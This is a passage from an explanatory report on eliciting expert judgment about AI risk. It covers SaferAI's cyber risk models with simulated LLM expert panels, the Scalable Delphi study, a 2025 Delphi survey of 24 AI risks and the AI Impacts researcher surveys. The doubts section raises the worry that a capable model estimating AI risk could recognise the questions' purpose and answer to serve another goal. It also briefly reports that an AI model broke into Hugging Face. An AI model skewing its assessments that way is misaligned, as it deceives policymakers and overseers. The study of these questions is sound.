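In a pilot study that SaferAI published in March 2025, experts estimated a single factor, the chance that attackers would succeed in developing a piece of malware. They were given a baseline of 25% without AI and gave a new probability for each of five Cybench tasks. *Scalable Delphi*, which repeated the exercise with language models, compares the results from two human panels and two simulated ones. The panels' averages were between 27% and 34% for an AI that could solve only the easiest task, and between 38% and 82% for one that could solve the hardest.

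In a full risk model, a probability like this is one step in a chain. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the steps. The expected loss per year is then

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The table shows how a change in one step affects the result. The numbers of attackers and attempts come from the cyber study's ransomware model, using its baselines and the human panel's median answers. The chance of success and the damage are invented.

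| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 10 | 200 | 1% | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| AI raises one step from 25% to 50% | 10 | 200 | 2% | $0.5 million | $20 million |
| AI also brings more attackers and attempts | 30 | 400 | 2% | $0.5 million | $120 million |

Doubling one step doubles the loss, whichever step it is. The two counts together multiply it by six.

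The full calculation uses distributions instead of single numbers. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this process many times. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the experts are weighted equally instead of by Cooke's performance weights. Drawing every value from the same expert keeps that expert's related estimates together instead of mixing them with those of other experts.

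For counts and dollar amounts, which have no natural upper limit, the team used a distribution with the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

The highest value can therefore raise the mean considerably. If the lowest value is 5, the most likely 10 and the highest 75, the mean is 20, twice the most likely value.

### What the human panel produced

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part, a group the team calls a convenience sample. They covered only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Even for that one, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a reason, and the experts repeated them all in a second round. The work took weeks or months, even though the team saved effort by not asking about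 steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. According to *Scalable Delphi*, the experts left about 13% of the spaces for reasons blank.

The experts disagreed far more about counts and amounts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about counts and amounts grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The difference may be partly arithmetical, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. The upper tail of the distribution raised the average estimated loss so much that at least three quarters of the simulated results fell below it.

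The team also checked whether experts were less certain when their views were unusual. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's mean. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts tended to give wider ranges when they were far from the group, while others hardly did. The correlations don't show who was right, since an outlier may know something the group doesn't.

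A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of a factor. Some mistakes are to be expected with 50 estimates to fill in.

*Scalable Delphi* reports that a measure of the spread within the human panel fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The experts moved closer together after the discussion but kept most of their disagreement, which the protocol allows.

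### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight kinds of attack, the SaferAI team used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a human panel, prompting it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

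The ransomware model allowed a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Small gaps can compound when probabilities are multiplied. For example, six probabilities that are each 6% too low give a product that is 31% too low. For counts and amounts, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate.

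This affects how to read the paper's main result, because the finding that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios rests almost entirely on simulated experts. In the other two, the expected damage fell. The team attributes this partly to the expectation, given in the written reasons, that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly to the shape of the ranges. Suppose a factor has the skewed baseline above, with values of 5, 10 and 75 and a mean of 20. If a simulated expert answers 8, 12 and 16, the most likely value rises but the mean falls to 12. The expected damage then drops because the range is narrower, even though the AI supposedly helps. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

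*Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, first appeared in February 2026 and is a more systematic test. It uses a language model to simulate panels of five experts with different professional backgrounds. Another instance of the model mediates, summarising the first answers and arguments anonymously before the panel answers again. Repeating the human ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $10.94.

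In one set of experiments with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores on three benchmarks, and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory does not seem to explain the result, because the models did much worse when they had to give Cybench scores without seeing any others.

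These correlations slightly overstate the panels' skill. BountyBench has three types of task, and AI systems score far higher on one type than another, so an estimator can get a correlation of 0.79 just by knowing the average for each type. Within a type, the panels' correlation was about 0.71. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. More importantly, the experiment tests whether a language model can estimate a missing benchmark score. The risk models rely on experts to estimate what attackers can do with an AI given its score, and there are no known answers to check those estimates against.

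For that step, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare simulated panels with human ones. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreeing with one of them is limited evidence of accuracy. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were again close to the human medians on probabilities, but not on counts. The table shows the median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task, and the last row is the product of the two medians.

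| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The Opus panel's total is 13 times the human one and 19 times GPT-5.1's. Both simulated panels gave similar reasons, including the same limits on the number of attackers, so the reasons don't help a reader decide which total to believe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had erred on the low side in SaferAI's own comparison. The choice of language model seems to matter more than the invented backgrounds, which makes a panel of five personas on one model much closer to one opinion than to five. After the mediator's summary, different simulated experts running on the same model were 0.5 points apart on average, while the same simulated expert on two different models was 4.4 points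 apart.

In the second round, a summary of the panel's answers can lead an expert who read the question correctly towards the majority's mistake, as happened with a question about ransom payments. The instructions said that 30% of victims paid, and that those who did paid $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the average among victims who paid, and the human panel read it that way. On each simulated panel, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus expert first answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was unusually high. The fifth GPT-5.1 expert kept its answer and pointed out that the others had probably mixed in the chance of payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the first-round estimates for the lowest level of AI capability were within 6% of $550,000.

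They also reran the ice-sheet study from the previous section. For 2050 with strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers added observations made after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. It is hard to reconvene 22 glaciologists whenever new data arrive, so the ability to revise an old assessment is probably the strongest argument for simulated panels, provided that the first assessment was sound.

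### Doubts about simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 report of a workshop with 22 experts, records mixed views of the approach. Some participants worried that it was new and had little empirical support. There was also strong interest in finding out whether it works, because suitable human experts are scarce.

The report raises a circularity problem, since a language model that estimates the dangers of language models is assessing systems like itself. More capable models might recognise the purpose of the questions and give answers that serve some other goal. Human experts also have stakes, but an organiser can ask them about their employers and funding, and there is no comparable disclosure for a language model. Policymakers may also trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate.

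Validation is difficult for both kinds of expert, for ordinary cybercrime as well as for catastrophes that have yet to happen. Attackers don't publish their failures, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed. The workshop report suggests at least checking whether a model's conclusions hold under reasonable changes in its inputs, though a model can pass that check and still be wrong.

The people assessing these methods are not fully independent of the people who built them. Fritz is an author of both *Scalable Delphi* and SaferAI's cyber paper, and three SaferAI researchers who worked on the cyber paper also helped write the workshop report. Employees of Cisco, which sells security products, co-wrote the cyber paper. These ties matter when one of these papers cites another as support.

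### AI forecasters in 2026

The case for AI forecasters is much stronger on questions whose answers will soon be known. In July 2026, AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasts of future events. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. An organiser who needs probabilities for events in the next few months now has good reason to include AI forecasts.

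The evidence is weaker for the questions in SaferAI's models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that ForecastBench has not yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Those questions are also conditional, and a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true and somebody measures the result. Long-range forecasts also go unscored for a long time. The simulated panels' disagreement about sea level in 2300 suggests how far apart two capable models can be when neither has had feedback.

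Murray and colleagues propose getting measured outcomes from experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI. Researchers would record the risk model's predictions beforehand. Because the experiment would meet the condition in the forecasts, researchers could score both the human and simulated panels against the result. Such experiments are expensive, and they can only test AI systems that already exist.

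## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The Delphi method, from which the IDEA protocol derives, also has experts answer alone, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. But Delphi panelists stay anonymous and never need to meet, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. According to the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, early Delphi studies repeated the process four times. Opinions usually converged but occasionally split into two camps, which the organisers also considered useful because it clarified the reasoning on each side.

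Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland applied the method to AI in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They collected judgments from 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk. Their questions were far less precise than those in SaferAI's earlier study, which asked nine people about one kind of cyberattack in great detail.

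### How the study worked

The risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery, one of the study's five organisers, had led. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team sent tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

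Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
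|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

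The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw how the group had answered, along with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could revise their ratings. The questionnaire already contained their earlier answers, so they only had to edit the ones they wanted to change. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds.

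### The estimates

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or a failure of the AI itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

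| Risk | Experts in this risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

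Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. Each risk had its own set of raters, so the ranking partly compares different groups of people. The smallest group rated environmental harm.

The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the real one and seeing how much the average changes. They measure how much the result depends on which experts took part, not how much the experts disagreed or how far the average might be from the truth.

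The intervals still allow a rough estimate of the disagreement. For dangerous capabilities, the interval extends about 4.75 points either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying by the square root of 120 gives a standard deviation of about 27 points among the individual answers. Answers could not be below zero, so a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% means a minority must have given very high figures. For example, a hypothetical panel in which three quarters say 6% and one quarter says 68% would have the same average and nearly the same spread.

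The median of that invented panel is only 6%. If the real answers are similarly lopsided, fewer than 18 risks might have a median of at least 10%. The team didn't report medians, but it has put its data online, so anyone can check. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, but the headline figures are averages.

### What counted as a catastrophe

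An outcome could reach the top level through any of the ten areas of harm. A million deaths and $100 billion in losses therefore count the same, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues concede that the criteria may not be equivalent and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

In a pilot with six experts, the financial threshold was $10 billion. The team raised it to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and at least one expert asked where to put them.

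Some experts thought even the higher threshold was too low. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and experts commenting on both fraud and cyberattacks said that AI-related losses already exceeded that rate. Someone who believes this can predict a catastrophe by 2030 just by assuming that losses continue at the present rate. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the losses would reach the threshold even if society as a whole was flourishing. By contrast, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% was thinking of autonomous weapons that could threaten anyone's survival.

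An average of 21% can therefore combine near-certainty that financial losses will continue with a small probability of mass death. The published estimates don't separate the two, so readers can't use them to work out the panel's probability of a million deaths.

The estimates also lack proper resolution criteria. One expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. If criminals used AI to commit $150 billion of fraud by 2030 but would have stolen $120 billion anyway, the full $150 billion would count as a catastrophe but the extra $30 billion would not.

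Comparing the Delphi study's estimates with forecasts of human extinction is misleading. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasters in an earlier tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. The Delphi study's figure of 21.5% in five years does not show that its experts were more alarmed about the same danger, because extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the study's threshold requires, and the study also counts losses of $100 billion in which nobody dies. An expert could consistently give 20% to the Delphi question and almost zero to extinction.

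Tournament forecasts of catastrophes that kill about 800 million people are a closer comparison. Saeri and colleagues put these forecasts at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. Some of that gap may come from the choice of experts, but it is impossible to tell how much because the definitions differ.

Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, since estimates of 2% and 20% would pass it. The Metaculus question they cite asks about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, a much lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for money than the study's.

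### Beliefs reported as odds

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes in the scale could move some risks above or below it. They also list as limitations that the panelists were risk specialists without a forecasting track record, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

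This caution is easily lost in news coverage. CFO Dive, a business news site, wrote that rogue or weaponised AI "poses 10% odds" of catastrophic harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) begins with a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and mentions the $100 billion alternative only further down. The 21.5% estimate behind that figure is for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, not for AI acquiring them.

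The researchers themselves are not always careful. In a heading on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they write that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, although the sentence below it attributes this to the experts' judgment. The paper compares the 10% figure with limits used in risk governance, such as those in dam-safety guidelines, and concludes that such a risk would be intolerable under many frameworks. This comparison relies heavily on a number that depends on where the team set its thresholds. It would be more persuasive if the figure were the probability of a million deaths and did not also cover large financial losses.

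Another mistake would be to combine the 18 risks into one probability. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. The actual figure is presumably somewhere between, because the categories overlap. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and people might also blame it on weak regulation or a race between developers. The paper notes that the team did not ask for a joint probability, and MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the figures.

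The experts gave their final estimates in November 2025. Axios reported the estimates in July 2026, alongside the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The experts had answered before that incident, so their estimates can't reflect it. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the study to see how opinions change as AI develops.

### Where the experts agreed

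The study has a formal rule for consensus on how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it, both rated from 1 to 5. The rule doesn't apply to the probabilities of catastrophe. For consensus, at least 90% of the answers must be within one point of the median. According to the main text, more than 60% must also be exactly on the median, but a supplement to the paper gives this figure as 50%.

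The experts mostly agreed that users and the public were highly vulnerable, and that general-purpose AI developers and governments had the most responsibility. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel reached consensus on 81% of the group-risk combinations with a median vulnerability rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

Part of this difference is arithmetical. The median can be 5 only if at least half the experts choose 5, which guarantees some agreement, but it can be 3 even when answers are spread evenly across all five levels. A reader who sees "moderately vulnerable" might think the experts considered the danger moderate, when some thought it extreme and others negligible.

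The 90% condition is easier to meet when the median is 3 than when it is 5. Answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of a median of 3, but only 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5. The lack of consensus in the middle of the scale therefore reflects substantial disagreement and not just a strict rule.

The paper separates kinds of disagreement well. Saeri and colleagues consider disputes about vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could settle them. Disputes about responsibility depend more on values. For example, measuring AI's effects would not settle the experts' disagreement about who is responsible for discrimination by AI. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because a knife made too blunt for crime would be useless for everything else. Another thought that cloud providers were highly responsible, because their prices determine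 whether customers can afford tools that check for bias.

Other disagreements came from the wording. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, and experts interpreted the questions about AI welfare differently. The team left those ratings out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant.

All the experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most, and only 26.8% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in the severity ratings, which may be partly because the experts could now choose risks outside their own fields.

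### Learning or conformity?

If a panel's answers converge over several rounds, the experts may have learned from one another or simply moved towards the majority. In early experiments, researchers tested Delphi on questions with known answers and found that it made group estimates more accurate. How much people changed their answers depended on their distance from the group's median, which looks like conformity, but also on their distance from the truth, which suggests that they were drawing on real knowledge as well. In the Great Barrier Reef test of the IDEA protocol, second answers were likewise more accurate, although participants also talked to one another.

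Comments in the AI study show that at least some experts responded to arguments. One raised their vulnerability rating for schools and universities from minimal to high after reading other people's comments, citing the spread of AI tutoring and grading tools and the sensitivity of student records. Others knowingly stayed outside the consensus. One kept rating regulators as minimally responsible for AI fraud, comparing the majority's view to holding judges responsible for crime. But the team chose these excerpts partly for their clear and distinctive reasoning, so the excerpts probably leave out anyone who moved towards the majority without explaining why.

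Anonymity removes only some of the pressure to conform, Bolger and Wright conclude in *Improving the Delphi process* after reviewing research in social psychology. They also warn that a panelist's confidence may reflect status rather than expertise. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that people may give up legitimate dissent once they see which way the majority leans, and that the organisers' summaries can steer a panel. *Delphi Critique*, which is much harsher, describes the method's results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and reports that the answers of experts and laypeople are usually indistinguishable.

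These warnings apply to several features of the AI study. The charts of earlier answers showed everyone where the majority was. A language model summarised the comments, and the arguments it emphasised could have influenced the panel, though experts could also read the comments in full. The pre-filled answers, by contrast, made it easy to change nothing, which discourages both conformity and learning. Also, 58 people left before the end. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, the group could have appeared to converge without anyone changing their mind.

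Saeri and colleagues don't report a comparison between rounds, so their paper doesn't show whether the answers converged. A comparison would be useful, but it could only show how opinions moved. The early experimenters could distinguish learning from conformity because they knew the right answers, which won't be available for the AI study until at least 2030. Until then, agreement on this panel is weak evidence that the shared view is correct.

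### The funder and the panel

The five organisers declare no competing interests. They acknowledge that some panelists may work for organisations with a commercial or political stake in AI, but argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of such interests. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) repeats this argument.

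Anonymity protects panelists who want to disagree with their employer or a famous colleague, but it also makes self-interested answers harder to detect. Nine panelists worked for leading AI companies, and others worked for organisations that campaign on AI safety. These groups might lean in opposite directions, but the combined results don't show whether they did. The team could have reported average answers for each type of employer without identifying anyone, at least for the larger groups.

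Many of the panelists are also co-authors. The paper lists 188 authors with their affiliations, so readers can identify many of the participants but can't see their individual answers. Authorship is a reasonable reward for three rounds of apparently unpaid work, but it gives panelists a stake in how people receive the study. The organisers also have a professional stake, since the study uses and promotes their own list of risks.

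Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work. According to the paper, the bank reviewed the study's design but had no influence on how the team collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. Two bank employees are co-authors, and IDM, a trade publication, reports that both joined the panel. The competing interests section doesn't mention the two employees. It states that no authors with competing interests took part in the design, but not whether these two were involved in the bank's review.

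Two people could hardly have changed the main results. If both had switched from 0% to 100% on dangerous capabilities, the average would have risen by less than 2 percentage points. The same switch on environmental harm, which had only 34 raters, would have raised the average by about 6 points. The review of the design matters more, because the choice of questions and thresholds affected every answer. There is no evidence that the bank used the review to push the study in any direction, and the paper discloses both the funding and the review. The press releases from MIT Sloan and the University of Queensland mention neither, although both releases describe anonymity as a safeguard against individual interests.

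## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Experts in the Delphi study answered over three rounds and saw one another's comments. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead writes to thousands of AI researchers and has each answer once, without discussion, feedback or access to other people's answers. Every answer counts equally. The project focuses its effort on choosing whom to ask and how to word the questions.

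The latest survey ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the fullest press account of the sample in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

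Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at such venues. The survey therefore draws on less inside knowledge, but its respondents also have fewer conflicts of interest.

### Who answers

Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the 2023 survey. The team tested its questions on people who thought aloud while answering. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received about $50 each, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end.

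People who fear AI may be more likely to reply to the surveys. Grace therefore looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI didn't produce the 5% figure, but it isn't evidence of what the people who never replied believe. In 2024 the team gave them a link for explaining why they had declined, and only twelve people used it.

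### From 2061 to 2042

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates in the table are the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
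| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 12 years closer in the next year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the shift. But AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two venues to six in 2023, and most respondents differ from survey to survey, so the table can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

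The one check on individuals points the other way. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 survey's overall result was not significantly different from that of 2016. (The LEAP panel, a later case, questions the same people repeatedly.)

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for this was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task.

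This order is backwards. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

The gap has appeared before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the occupation date in the 2022 survey was 2164. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people getting the question about occupations.

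The two sets of questions do differ in other ways. Only the task questions include an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation questions follow questions about particular jobs, and picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the word "task" doesn't. Nobody knows how much of the gap these differences explain.

People citing the surveys also mix up definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person when they report the 69-year gap from 2023. That much weaker definition comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a much older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

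### Asking for a year or for a probability

The answers also depend on whether respondents estimate a number of years or a probability. Half the respondents get a fixed-probability version, in which they estimate how many years it will take for an event to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half get a fixed-year version, in which they estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 or 40 years (50 instead of 40 for full automation). Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, so they should agree.

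Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table shows the medians for two of the questions.

| Question | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

For a date 20 years away, the typical researcher's probability was 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. Asking for the probability by a fixed year nearly always gives later dates than asking for the year that matches a fixed probability, even for a single ordinary job such as shop assistant. When respondents were asked for the year by which that job would have a 50% chance of being automated, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Others were asked for the chance by 2043, and their median answer was 50%, so half of them thought automation by then was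 no more likely than not.

These gaps probably arise because researchers work out their answers on the spot instead of reporting a settled probability for each year, and the wording affects what they think of. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. Grace also lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's main limitations.

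In an IDEA or Delphi exercise, somebody could have pointed out the contradiction and asked the experts to reconsider. AI Impacts shows each researcher only some of the versions, which isolates the effect of wording but gives nobody the chance to notice and resolve the conflict. Changes between surveys are probably more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording has stayed almost the same and both dates have moved earlier.

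### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The analyst multiplies the *n* experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

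pooled odds = (0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) = 0.0835

pooled probability = 0.0835/1.0835 = 7.7%

Changing one answer at a time shows what each method responds to.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 60% | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 90% | 23.6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| 0.01, 2, 5, 20, 60% | 17.4% | 5% | 3.2% |

The mean doesn't show that most of the group thinks the event unlikely, because one person's 60% supplies more than two thirds of the total. The median doesn't reflect that person's answer at all, and would be the same if all five had said 5%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers. If the expert who said 1% moves to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, but the pooled odds fall by more than half.

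Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if news doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether the experts update before or after the analyst combines their answers. The ordinary mean lacks this property. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however likely the others think the event is, and people who answer 0% in a survey have rarely ruled the event out.

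For this reason Adamczewski could not use it on the AI Impacts data, which contain many answers of exactly 0% or 100%. One remedy is to move extreme answers inwards first. Adamczewski found that raising answers below 10% to 10%, and lowering those above 90% to 90%, gave roughly the same curve as the plain mean. Doing this to the five invented answers gives 18.0%, which is also close to their plain mean. Using the mean is thus a bit like treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%, which is odd in a survey that asks for 10% and 90% dates.

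The choice between mean and median matters for the survey's most quoted figure. In 2024, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio also reports two shares that are more informative than either average: with three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

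What the number refers to is also easily lost. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that headlines about the 2023 survey all reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. (A later section looks at how an official report uses such figures.)

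Averaging dates is even worse than averaging probabilities, since a date can be only a little too early but thousands of years too late. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, where respondents could choose any year up to 5000, the mean 50% date was 22 to 47 years later than the median in each of the four groups. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents typed their own numbers. The median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the mean was 1,310.

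### Adamczewski's reanalysis

AI Impacts combines researchers' forecasts by averaging probabilities rather than dates. Each researcher supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each researcher's points, then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is when the average probability reaches 50%.

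A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were bad. One researcher gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point. Adamczewski developed the software that produced these curves and sells access to it, but the new curves made almost no difference to the combined result.

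Adamczewski also took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
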